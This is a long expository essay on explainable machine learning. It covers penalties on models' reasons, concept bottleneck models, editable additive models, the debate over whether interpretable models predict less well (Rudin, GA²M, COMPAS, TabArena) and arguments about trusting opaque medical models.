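*L* = − Σₙ Σₖ *y*ₙₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ ( *A*ₙⱼ × ∂[Σₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ]/∂*x*ₙⱼ )² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here *n* indexes the training cases, *k* the possible answers, *j* the features (the pixels, in an image) and *i* the network's weights θ. The part before λ₁ penalises wrong answers. *y* is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, and *ŷ* is the probability the network gives each answer. If the network gives the right answer a probability of 0.8, the penalty for that case is 0.22. If it gives 0.3, the penalty is 1.20.

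The term after λ₁ penalises wrong reasons. The expert sets *A* to 1 wherever a feature is irrelevant and to 0 everywhere else. The derivative, or input gradient, measures how much the logarithms of the network's probabilities would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. With λ₁ at 1,000, the usual setting in the experiments, a gradient of 0.02 at one pixel marked irrelevant adds 1,000 × 0.0004, or 0.4, to the loss, about as much as a moderately wrong answer does. The last term keeps the weights small, a standard precaution against fitting noise.

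Ross and colleagues used handwritten digits with the same kind of misleading patch. Their network, which was very small even for 2017, reached 96 per cent accuracy on ordinary digits but only 55 per cent on test digits with random patches. When they set *A* to 1 on the patches, accuracy returned to its level on ordinary digits.

Another of their experiments shows most clearly why labels are not enough. They made small coloured images in which two rules always gave the same answer, one about the four corners and one about three pixels in the top row. The labels fitted both rules, so the network could learn either, and it learned the corner rule every time. When they penalised it for relying on the corners, it learned the top-row rule instead. This took about 1,000 marked images, or 5 per cent of the data, but 50 were enough when every training batch included some of them.

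For cases where nobody knows the right reasons in advance, Ross and colleagues trained a network, then trained another with a penalty for relying on the features the first had used most, and repeated the process. An expert can then choose among several accurate models that work in different ways. On the digits with patches, the first repetition was enough to restore ordinary accuracy. The expert has much less work to do, because they judge a handful of finished models instead of marking hundreds of images.

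### Leaves on a bed of agar

In these experiments the researchers had planted the shortcuts themselves. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) found one by accident, as they describe in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*. They photographed discs cut from the leaves of sugar beet plants, some infected with a fungus, on agar, a nutrient jelly. Their camera recorded many more wavelengths than the eye can see. A convolutional network, then the standard type for images, told healthy discs from infected ones with 99 per cent balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two groups). That was suspicious because only about half the infected discs had visible spots.

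Heat maps showed that the network identified infected discs largely by the agar, which reflected light differently under infected leaves. A plant biologist judged that the background was never a valid reason for a classification. The researchers therefore marked everything outside the leaf as irrelevant in every image and retrained the network with a version of the penalty from Ross and colleagues. The new heat maps highlighted the leaf, and often the spots themselves.

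The correction lowered balanced accuracy on the ordinary test images from 99 to 95 per cent, so anyone comparing the networks on that figure would have chosen the flawed original. The group had no images free of the shortcut, so they painted over the agar in the test images. With the average colour of the background, the original network scored 81 per cent and the corrected one 87. With the average colour of the whole image, the original fell to 50 per cent, no better than guessing, and the corrected network scored 82.

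This is good evidence that the correction changed what the network did as well as its heat map. The correction was probably incomplete, though. The corrected network still lost 8 and 13 points when the background changed, either because it still made some use of the agar or because the painted images were unlike any it was trained on. With ordinary colour photographs, Schramowski and colleagues could not stop the network from using the background with any of the settings they tried. Those photographs contain much less information about the disease, and a network can stop using an irrelevant feature without losing accuracy only if the data contain a relevant one it can use instead.

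### Concepts that a doctor can overwrite

Marking pixels is an awkward way for a radiologist to disagree with a model. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) designed networks that first predict named concepts, such as a bone spur or a narrowed joint, and then calculate the answer from those concepts alone. The doctor can overwrite a wrong concept, and the network recalculates the answer. The correction affects only that decision and does not retrain the model.

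Suppose a model grades arthritis in a knee X-ray from 0 to 3 with the formula 0.1 + 0.6 × narrowing + 0.5 × spur, and rates both concepts 2 for severity. The grade is 0.1 + 1.2 + 1.0, or 2.3. If the radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and changes its value to 0, the grade drops to 1.3. The radiologist could also make this change just to find out what the model would have concluded without the spur.

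Koh and colleagues built such models for knee X-rays, using a 2015 network design to predict ten concepts. The constraint did not reduce accuracy. The typical error was between 0.42 and 0.44 of a grade, depending on the training method, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. Replacing two of the predicted concepts with their true values cut the error to about 0.3.

No radiologist took part in that test. A program supplied the true values from readings already in the data set, in a fixed order, so nobody had to notice which concepts were wrong. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) reports an experiment with live participants, which suggests that having to notice the errors matters a great deal. The odds that people changed a concept were about five times as high when the model had detected the concepts wrongly as when it had detected them correctly.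 Their corrections were therefore fairly well targeted, but they made few of them. The fitted odds imply that a typical participant intervened in only about 12 per cent of the trials where the model had detected concepts wrongly, or 35 per cent excluding participants who did not use the feature.

Another difficulty can arise when engineers train both halves of the model together. The first half can use small differences in the number it gives each concept to pass other information to the second. It might learn to give a spur 0.61 in images from one hospital and 0.69 in images from another where severe arthritis is more common. A doctor would read both as "probably a spur", but the second half would use the difference to adjust the grade. Overwriting the number with 1 removes that information, which can make the grade less accurate.

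Koh and colleagues saw a similar result when they trained a model mainly to get the grade right and gave the concepts little weight. Putting in the true concepts slightly increased its error. The safest design was to train the two halves separately, with the second half learning only from true concept values, so that it never learned to use any other information in them. Without corrections, this model had a slightly higher error than the other two versions (0.435 against 0.418), but it did best when a program corrected all ten concepts. A hospital would therefore need to know how often its doctors will correct the concepts before it can choose the better model.

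### Redrawing a curve

An expert can also change a model directly, without retraining it, if its parts are simple enough. A generalized additive model has a separate curve for each measurement and adds up the values from these curves. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool that displays the curves and lets a user smooth, flatten or delete parts of them.

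A physician on the team used it on a model that predicted which children would receive treatment for sepsis, based on the records of 26,564 patients. The temperature curve peaked at about 96°F (35.6°C), although there is no physiological reason for the risk to be higher there than at 95°F. The physician replaced the peak with a straight line. The curve also dipped between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors had waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down before they treated for sepsis. The physician flattened the dip, since it could have made very feverish children look safer than they were.

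Some edits reflected values more than facts. The predicted risk fell at very low blood pressures, where the few readings were probably measurement errors. The physician raised the score for that whole range to 0.38 on the model's logarithmic scale, which multiplies the odds by 1.46. This makes false alarms more likely, but the physician preferred them to missed cases.

The tool also shows how an edit changes accuracy on a sample of patients. In a model of the risk of dying from pneumonia, the predicted risk dropped sharply after the age of 100, and the team raised it to match that of slightly younger patients. The edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients in the sample and caused two more misclassifications, which lowered accuracy by 0.0004. In the same model, asthma lowered the predicted risk, probably because patients with asthma had received faster and more intensive care, and the team removed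 that effect too.

Such figures cannot show whether an edit is right. The records used to check the model contain the same treatment effects that distorted it, so a good edit can reduce accuracy on them. Testing whether an edit is right would require data from patients treated under different conditions, and Wang and colleagues reported no such results. To evaluate the tool, they asked seven data scientists, most from outside medicine, whether it was useful, and the participants liked it very much.

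### Medical images since 2025

*RoentMod*, a 2026 paper on chest X-rays, lists three established kinds of shortcut: marks that reveal which hospital or ward an image came from, signs of the patient's age, sex and size, and devices such as pacemakers and tubes. It proposes finding and correcting shortcuts with synthetic modifications of X-rays, which are similar to CAIPI's altered copies. *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, also from 2026, instead trains the classifier on its own heat maps, so that changes around the edge of an image affect it less.

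A correction can measurably improve a model's explanations without improving its accuracy. In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) added a penalty on explanations to the training of medical image models and varied its form and strength. The heat maps consistently matched the clinical annotations better, while accuracy stayed about the same. The correction may still be worthwhile, since correcting for a shortcut should improve accuracy only where the shortcut fails. But that improvement has to be measured there, for instance on images from a hospital that uses different markers. In the sugar beet experiment, the gains appeared only after the researchers had altered the background.

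### Corrections that miss their target

The penalty from Ross and colleagues acts on the explanation, so it changes the model's behaviour only to the extent that the explanation reflects that behaviour. An input gradient accurately describes the effect of a tiny change to a pixel, but a network can be insensitive to tiny changes in the marker on every training image and still give a different answer when the marker is removed.

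The formula has another gap when there are only two possible answers. If the network gives one of them the probability *p*, the penalised quantity is (1 − 2*p*) times the slope of the log-odds. This quantity is zero when *p* is 0.5, however strongly the forbidden pixel affects the answer. The penalty is therefore weakest in borderline cases, where a shortcut could most easily change the decision.

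Schramowski and colleagues applied their penalty to the network's last convolutional layer rather than to the pixels. Each position in that layer combines information from a wide area of the image, so a position over the edge of a leaf can also contain information about the agar around it. A heat map that stays within the leaf therefore doesn't prove that the network ignores the background, which makes their test with painted backgrounds more convincing than their heat maps.

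Some shortcuts cannot be marked on an image. A radiologist can circle a marker or a pacemaker, but signs of age and sex are spread across the whole chest. It is also not always clear that these signs are shortcuts. An enlarged heart is more common in older people, so a doctor might want the model to take some account of age but not to diagnose from age alone. A mask cannot be used to specify this because it only permits or forbids the use of a region.

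How much expert time a correction takes depends mostly on how general it is. A biologist had to decide only once that the model should ignore the background, and software could apply that decision to every leaf. Outlining the diseased area in thousands of X-rays requires a specialist to judge each image. Koh and colleagues' knee data comprised 36,369 X-ray records with ten concepts each, or more than 360,000 values, which radiologists had already recorded for another purpose. Labelling concepts can reduce the amount of training data needed, and one version of their model matched an ordinary network with only about a quarter of the data. However, Wondimu and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Honeycutt and colleagues, which found that giving feedback can lower people's trust in a system whether or not the feedback improves it.

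Experts can also be wrong, and these methods build their mistakes into the model along with their knowledge. The seven data scientists in Wang and colleagues' study looked at a curve from a loan model in which applicants with almost no debt appeared less likely to repay than those with a little. Five thought this made sense, because such people may have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five raised the curve anyway, one because other measurements already covered experience and the other because people should not be penalized for having no debt. Another kept the pattern, and another would not change it without asking a finance expert. These choices would produce different models and different loan refusals.

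An expert can more safely rule out a plainly wrong reason than prescribe the right one. After its correction, the sugar beet network could still identify infected leaves with no visible spots. If the biologist had insisted that only visible spots counted, the penalty would have discouraged the network from using whatever signs it had found in the rest of the leaf. Kulesza and colleagues recommend that a system always act on its user's feedback and make every change easy to undo. That works well for one person's email, but in a hospital, a doctor's mistaken correction would affect every patient the model assesses until somebody noticed it, and checking the model's accuracy on the old records might not reveal the mistake.

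## Whether an understandable model predicts less well

Experts can redraw a curve or overwrite a concept only if the model is simple enough to read, and according to premise 2 of the argument for explainable AI, such models usually predict less well. DARPA drew this trade-off as a chart in its 2016 call for proposals, and Holzinger and colleagues called it "inherent" in 2017, but neither measured it. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objected in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that the chart's axes have no units. She also doubted that anyone would think it fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018.

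### Putting a number on the trade-off

To test the claim, one needs a limit on complexity. Let *R*(*f*) be the share of new cases that a model *f* gets wrong, and let *C* be the greatest complexity a user can follow, such as five rules. The cost of being understandable is then

gap(*C*) = [lowest *R*(*f*) among models no more complex than *C*] − [lowest *R*(*f*) among all models]

If the best possible list of five rules gets 14 per cent of cases wrong and the best possible model of any kind gets 12 per cent wrong, the gap is two percentage points. This gap can never be negative, and allowing more rules can only shrink it or leave it unchanged.

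The gap in accuracy between understandable and complex models depends on the data and on which models count as understandable. Suppose patients have an illness if and only if they have exactly one or all three of three findings, and each finding occurs independently in half of all patients. A model that adds up a score for each finding and applies a cut-off can do no better than the rule "ill if at most one finding is present". That rule is wrong for patients with none of the findings and for patients with all three. These are two of the eight equally common combinations, so the error is 25 per cent. Adding scores for pairs of findings lowers the error to 12.5 per cent at best. A decision tree with eight branches is always right and fits on a card. The gap is therefore 25 percentage points if only models with a score for each finding count as understandable, 12.5 if models with scores for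 pairs also count, and zero if small trees count.

In practice nobody knows the best possible models. Researchers compare the models their algorithms found using a limited number of patients, and a flexible algorithm may have fitted noise, so a simpler model can come out ahead. An interpretable model can also lose because the algorithm searched badly. Older tree-building programs add conditions one at a time, and Rudin warns that they might use 200 where five would be just as accurate. She recommends searching for the model that minimises

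(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ at 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce error by at least one percentage point to be included. A list of five rules with 14 per cent error scores 0.19 and a list of nine rules with 12 per cent error scores 0.21, so the program keeps the shorter list. Finding the list with the lowest possible score is computationally hard in general, but an algorithm called CORELS found it in under a minute for a set of criminal records from Florida.

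### Additive models with pairs of measurements

The generalized additive models that experts edited with GAM Changer have one curve for each measurement. They cannot represent the fact that one measurement changes the meaning of another. In 2015 Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, applied an extended version, called GA²M, that also has terms for pairs:

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = β₀ + Σⱼ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σᵢⱼ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

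Here *p* is the predicted probability, β₀ is a baseline, *f*ⱼ is the curve for measurement *j*, and *f*ᵢⱼ is a coloured map that gives a score for each combination of values of measurements *i* and *j*. The program fits the single curves first. It then ranks every pair of measurements by how much of the remaining error the pair explains, and adds the best few. In a model with 46 measurements, it kept ten of the 1,035 possible pairs.

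Suppose the model predicts deaths from pneumonia and the baseline is −2.20, which corresponds to a risk of 10 per cent. A patient aged 86 gets +0.35 for age and +1.00 for a temperature above 41.5°C. If the combination of age and breathing rate adds 0.10 and every other term is zero, the total is −0.75. The predicted risk is 1/(1 + e^0.75), or 32 per cent. A doctor can see that the fever contributed most. If the thermometer turns out to be faulty, the doctor can subtract the 1.00 and get a risk of 15 per cent.

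### The pneumonia patients with asthma

Caruana and colleagues describe a large research project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

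Another program in the project learned readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have sent home some of the people who most needed intensive care.

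The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew how to fix it, for example by deleting asthma from the data, but they worried about mistakes they could not see. If pregnant women had also received unusually aggressive treatment, the network might have counted pregnancy as protective, and nobody would have known. They chose logistic regression for use with patients because its asthma error was in a single weight that they could change.

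Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GA²M on 9,847 patients from the 1990s data and tested it on another 4,352. The asthma effect reappeared. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, perhaps for the same reason, and the original project had missed both effects. The odd shape of the heart-rate curve led the team to discover that the records gave a heart rate of zero for 91 per cent of patients, because staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal.

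The team also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, training the models on 195,901 patients and testing them on 100,823. The table gives the AUC of every model they compared. Random forests and LogitBoost combine many decision trees and are opaque.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmissions |
|---|---|---|
| GA²M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Additive model, single curves only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
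| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |

The GA²M scored highest for pneumonia and was 0.0002 behind the leader for readmission. The comparison does not include a neural network, the kind of model the doctors had turned down. In the 1990s, the networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on these pneumonia patients, which would put them roughly level with the GA²M.

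The readmission model is less clearly understandable. It has 4,456 terms, so Caruana and colleagues showed only the six largest for each of three patients. One patient had a predicted probability of 93 per cent, against an average of 9 per cent, so the terms must have added about 4.9 to the baseline log-odds. The six shown, all drugs associated with intensive chemotherapy, add 1.5. The rest comes from many smaller terms, and often up to a hundred terms matter for a given patient. A doctor could check any one of them but could hardly keep the whole sum in mind.

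### Three rules against COMPAS

Rudin argues more broadly that high-stakes decisions should rest on interpretable models, and that explaining an opaque model afterwards is a poor substitute. One reason is that people must combine a score with facts from outside the database, which is difficult when they don't know what the score already includes. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. It also needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of them, about 73 per cent of the forms will contain at least one error.

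As an alternative she presents a model that CORELS produced from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person

- is male and aged 18 to 20, or
- is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, or
- has more than three prior offences.

The model predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports, without giving figures, that the two models have similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions. Anyone can also see that the rules predict an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those who have never committed an offence, and can argue that no court should use them.

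However, the comparison is a weak test of premise 2. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, without a machine learning algorithm, and it is opaque because it is secret. Rudin notes that its documentation suggests people could understand the model if the company published it. Matching COMPAS therefore does not show that three rules can predict as well as the best opaque model, although Rudin also cites studies in which standard machine learning predicted reoffending no better than interpretable methods did.

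Her evidence from other fields bears more directly on the premise. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO asked competition entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Interpretable models were just as accurate, and an additive model won one of the prizes. In an earlier project on failures in New York's electricity grid, algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent. Reading the models helped Rudin's team find errors in the data and false assumptions about the data, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

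### When many models are almost equally good

Rudin's explanation for these results does not require nature to be simple. Limited data rarely single out one best model, and usually many different models do almost equally well. Researchers call these the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *Can we Agree?* (2023) defines the set as

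*R*(*F*, *f*\*, ε) = { *f* ∈ *F* such that *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + ε }

where *F* is a class of models, *L* measures their error, *f*\* is the best of them and ε is the tolerance. If the best model gets 12 per cent of cases wrong and the tolerance is two points, every model with an error of 14 per cent or less belongs to the set. The larger the set, the more likely it is to contain a model that people can understand.

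*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves this under certain assumptions, and *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives a geometric picture of the reasoning. Each model is a point, and models that make similar predictions lie close together. Assume every complicated model has a simple one within distance δ. If four non-overlapping circles of radius δ fit inside the Rashomon set, each contains a simple model, so at least four simple models are nearly as good as the best.

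The argument that an understandable model can predict as well as a complicated one assumes that a simple model lies close to every complicated one. This is plausible for a table of twenty meaningful measurements, but implausible for images if "simple" means using a handful of pixels. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends running several very different algorithms to see whether they perform about equally well. If they do, the Rashomon set, which is the set of models with close to the best accuracy, is probably large.

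However, the set is defined relative to the best model available. If a new algorithm cuts the lowest error from 12 to 9 per cent, a rule list with an error of 14 per cent no longer falls within a tolerance of two points, although its own accuracy hasn't changed. The argument also raises a problem for anyone who wants to learn from a readable model. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) found that additive models with the same accuracy can contradict one another about the effect of a measurement, and that models using very few measurements can miss patterns in rare groups of patients. A doctor can therefore see how one of these models makes predictions and still draw a false conclusion about the disease.

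### Tables of patient data

Older comparisons on tabular data mostly support Rudin. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand, who showed that simple models often achieved more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of data sets. In a 2019 systematic review, Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues examined 71 studies that compared logistic regression with machine learning for clinical prediction. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, they found no average difference in AUC, with a margin of error of about 0.03 either way for a typical model. In the 137 comparisons with a high risk of bias, machine learning was ahead by enough to raise an AUC of 0.75 to 0.81. Weak testing therefore probably accounts for much of machine learning's apparent advantage.

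Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning methods on 20 data sets. After 68,500 training runs, they concluded that there was no strict trade-off between predictive performance and interpretability for tabular data.

Unlike these comparisons, the TabArena benchmark (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) includes the newest pretrained networks for tables, the successors of the first TabPFN. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues examined 1,053 data sets by hand and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks. They rank methods by Elo, the chess rating system. A method with a 400-point lead over another should win on about 91 per cent of data sets, and a random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000. The interpretable entries include the explainable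 boosting machine (EBM), a widely used form of GA²M.

*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the full ranking as of the end of October 2026. The selection below shows a pretrained network, the conventional tree method XGBoost, and two interpretable methods. The last three entries are the versions that combine several tuned models.

| Method | All 51 data sets | 38 classification tasks | 13 regression tasks |
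|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained network) | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 |
| XGBoost | 1,359 | 1,365 | 1,444 |
| EBM | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 |
| Linear or logistic regression | 988 | 1,070 | 435 |

Based on these ratings, XGBoost should beat the EBM on about 65 per cent of data sets, but only 59 per cent of classification tasks, such as predicting whether a patient will die. The pretrained network should beat the EBM on 98 per cent. Prior Labs noted in September that the top ten contained only pretrained networks and highly optimised systems that build models automatically.

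Elo counts wins but ignores their size, so the same ranking also estimates how much error a user could avoid by switching to the best method for each data set. The average is 21 per cent for the EBM, 18 per cent for XGBoost and 4 per cent for Kumo-Tabular. For a model with an AUC of 0.85, closing a fifth of the gap to 1 would raise the AUC to 0.88. The interpretable model is almost as good as the opaque trees that were standard when Holzinger and colleagues wrote about an inherent tension, but for tables their claim has more support now than in 2017.

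The gap may be smaller at a particular hospital. TabArena leaves out data sets with fewer than 500 training cases and those where conditions change, as they do when a model moves to another hospital. Pretrained networks also did less well in the 2026 medical results, where TabPFN-3 scored below XGBoost on intensive-care records. However, the EBM's rating slightly overstates how well an understandable model predicts, because it comes from combining several models, which makes the result harder to understand. With default settings, the EBM scored 1,192.

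The choice among interpretable methods can matter more than the choice between an interpretable method and an opaque one. *XNNTab* (December 2025) compares models on seven data sets. On one, logistic regression had an F1 of 0.701 and XGBoost 0.716. On another, logistic regression had 0.358 and XGBoost 0.974, but an ordinary decision tree reached 0.932. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 interpretable methods with one another on 216 data sets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, were best at predicting quantities, but the methods had no stable ranking for yes-or-no outcomes. A team that finds one interpretable model inaccurate has therefore not shown that it needs an opaque one.

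### Making neural networks easier to read

Some researchers have tried to keep the accuracy of a neural network while making part of it readable. *XNNTab* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's internal values as a list of features, only a few of which are active for any one case. The resulting model came close to XGBoost on most of the seven data sets, scoring 0.634 against XGBoost's 0.638 on one and 0.752 against 0.750 on another, but it fell short on a third, with 0.878 against 0.942.

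*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) introduces KernelICL, which changes only the last step of a pretrained network called TabICL. KernelICL predicts a new patient's outcome as a weighted average of earlier patients' outcomes, and a doctor can inspect every weight. If three earlier patients have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and only the first two died, the predicted risk of death is 80 per cent. Across 55 data sets, KernelICL was right 82.88 per cent of the time, within 0.2 per cent of TabICL.

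That is a small loss in performance, but TabICL is no longer among the best methods. In the October ranking it scored 1,405 on classification, more than 500 points below the leader. The doctor also sees only part of the reasoning. The weights show which earlier patients counted, but a neural network calculated how similar they were to the new one, and the average doesn't show how it arrived at those similarities.

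### Images, free text and mixed records

Additive models work on tables because each column already means something. A single pixel in an X-ray means almost nothing, and whether a bright patch is a tumour depends on the shape and texture of everything around it. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes more generally that additive models lose accuracy where the answer depends on many inputs jointly, although they remain competitive on tables, especially small ones. Text poses the same problem. The notes "signs of pneumonia, no heart failure" and "no pneumonia, signs of heart failure" contain the same words, so a model that adds up a score for each word gives both the same total.

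The most accurate systems for images and free text are large neural networks. Nobody has built an equally accurate model that a person can follow from the pixels or words to the answer. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains on images, but argues that designers can build some interpretability into the networks without losing accuracy. Her 2019 example is a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph, such as the head and throat, with typical parts from its training images, such as those of a clay-colored sparrow. It adds up the similarities for each species and chooses the one with the highest total. Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on.

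These similarities determine the answer, whereas the factors given in a post-hoc explanation may not. But an opaque network calculates them, as in KernelICL. A birdwatcher can see that the network matched the throat and still not know whether it responded to the colour, the texture or the lighting. The concept bottleneck models for knee X-rays, which also predicted as well as an ordinary network, have the same limit, because a doctor can check the bone spur but not how the network detected it. For images, then, the gap in performance can be close to zero if an understandable last step is enough, but it remains large if the user must be able to follow every step.

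Hospital records that mix measurements with notes and scans fall in between. The readmission data included summaries of doctors' notes, and the GA²M handled them as well as the opaque tree models did. However, every model received the same prepared features, so the AUCs do not measure how much information the summaries had lost. A network trained on the original notes might find information that the features leave out. The New York team also worked with free text, from repair tickets, and its most accurate models used a few meaningful features that people had developed over repeated rounds of analysis. Developing such features takes skilled labour, and someone has to guess in advance what in the text will matter.

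### Which tasks the premise fits

Premise 2 is false as a general law. It fails most clearly for tables with a modest number of meaningful columns and a yes-or-no outcome, the kind of data behind many clinical risk scores. A good additive model usually comes close to the best tree methods on such tables and sometimes beats them. The premise holds for images and free text if "understandable" means that a person can follow the whole calculation. It also holds on average for tables when the comparison is with a pretrained network from 2026, but that average covers tasks from many fields, and there is too little evidence from hospitals to say how much accuracy a doctor would give up by using an understandable model.

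A hospital can measure the gap for its own task by training several interpretable models, including an additive model with pairwise interactions and a short rule list, and the strongest opaque models it can get. It would then test them all on patients from a later year or another hospital. Neither an average over 51 data sets nor a chart without units can replace that test.

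## Whether accuracy alone can justify an opaque model

Suppose a hospital runs those tests and the opaque model is clearly more accurate. According to premise 3 of the argument for explainable AI, this does not settle which model to use, because accuracy without reasons is not enough. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, challenged that view on Twitter on 20 February 2020. He asked readers to imagine that they had cancer and had to choose between a human surgeon with an 80 per cent cure rate and an AI surgeon with a 90 per cent cure rate that could not explain how it worked. He then asked whether they wanted the AI surgeon to be illegal.

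A patient who knows only those two numbers should choose the AI, which would cure 900 of every 1,000 patients while the human would cure 800. But Hinton's example favours accuracy more than most real cases do, because his figures are cure rates. Most medical models only make a diagnosis or a prediction, and how many patients they help depends on what doctors do next. Patients also seldom have a figure they know applies to them.

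### Changing the surgeon's case

The AI researcher Kate Crawford replied by asking about the 10 per cent whom the AI fails to cure. If its training data came mostly from white men, it might do consistently worse for women and Black people. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 patients belong to one group and 200 to another, and the AI cures 95 per cent of the larger group and 70 per cent of the smaller. The AI still cures 900 in total. If the human surgeon cures 80 per cent of both groups, patients in the smaller group should choose the human. A hospital that matched each group with the surgeon more likely to cure them would cure 920.

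*Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* (2022), an essay on this exchange, points out that the answer also depends on how often the two surgeons fail on the same cases. If both fail only on the most severe cases, the AI is always at least as good. But the AI might fail on the least typical 10 per cent of tumours and the human on the smallest 20 per cent. If size and typicality are unrelated, both would fail on only 2 per cent of tumours, so a hospital that picked the right surgeon for each patient could cure 98 per cent. The human figure is also an average over many surgical teams, some of which may beat the AI.

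The AI's 90 per cent cure rate might have been measured at a different hospital. If the group that the AI serves badly makes up 70 per cent of patients at the new hospital, and nothing else changes, the AI's cure rate there will be 77.5 per cent, lower than the human's.

Or the patient might be unusual. If only ten people in the trial had the same rare tumour and the AI cured seven of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its cure rate runs from about 35 to 93 per cent. The patient cannot tell from this whether the AI is better or worse than the human.

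The obvious remedies for these problems are separate cure rates for each group, figures from the patient's own hospital and more cases like the patient's, rather than an explanation of how the AI works. An explanation becomes valuable when similar cases are too rare to give a reliable cure rate, because a specialist who knew what the AI relied on could judge whether it would still work on the rare tumour.

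A patient who asks "why?" might be asking why the AI will cut along a particular line, which is a question about how it works. But the patient might also be asking why surgery is better than radiotherapy, and a doctor can answer that without knowing how the AI works.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London had defended the priority of accuracy in medicine a year before Hinton's tweet. His argument has four premises:

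1. Doctors rightly use treatments that work even when nobody knows how they work.
2. Theories about why a treatment should work are often wrong, so tests are a better guide.
3. Doctors' own judgements are often opaque.
4. Using a less accurate tool causes illness and death that a better one would have prevented.

London concludes that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" unless patients gain something that makes up for the lost accuracy.

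He supports the first premise with aspirin, which doctors prescribed for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and lithium, which has stabilised patients' moods for half a century for reasons that remain uncertain. He supports the second with radical mastectomy, which surgeons long preferred until trials disproved their theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. He contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where experts know the relevant causes well enough to give reliable explanations.

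The comparison with drugs is imperfect because aspirin acts on the body in much the same way in every hospital, whereas a model's predictions depend on how each hospital measures and records patient data. In Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia data, unmeasured heart rates appeared as zero. A hospital that entered a typical value instead would give the model a different heart rate for the same patient.

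Doctors also trust drugs because of trials that compare treated patients with untreated ones, as London accepts. He would limit each model to the tasks on which it has proved accurate, test it on several data sets and against standard care in prospective trials, and audit it afterwards. His argument therefore gives little support to a model that has scored well only on old records.

London also reinterprets the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. He thinks the model correctly predicted the risk of death under standard care, and the mistake would have been to use that prediction to decide who needs intensive care. He is right that these are different questions. But the researchers found the problem by reading a rule, before it could harm anybody. Further tests on the old records would have confirmed the pattern, and a trial might have revealed the danger only after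 patients with asthma had gone home and died.

Hinton shares the third premise. The University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives* reports his example of a handwritten number, which people and neural networks can both interpret without being able to explain how. However, a doctor who cannot explain a judgment can still take into account a steroid given that morning if a colleague mentions it, while a model without access to the drug chart cannot. The fourth premise applies only where an understandable model is less accurate, and for many tables of patient data the loss of accuracy is small.

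### Trusting a reliable process

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) use the theory of knowledge to defend opaque models. They argue that people are justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that usually gives trustworthy results, and that evidence can show an opaque program is such a process. If a reliable program calculates a chemotherapy dose, a doctor can therefore be justified in believing the dose is right without being able to follow the calculation.

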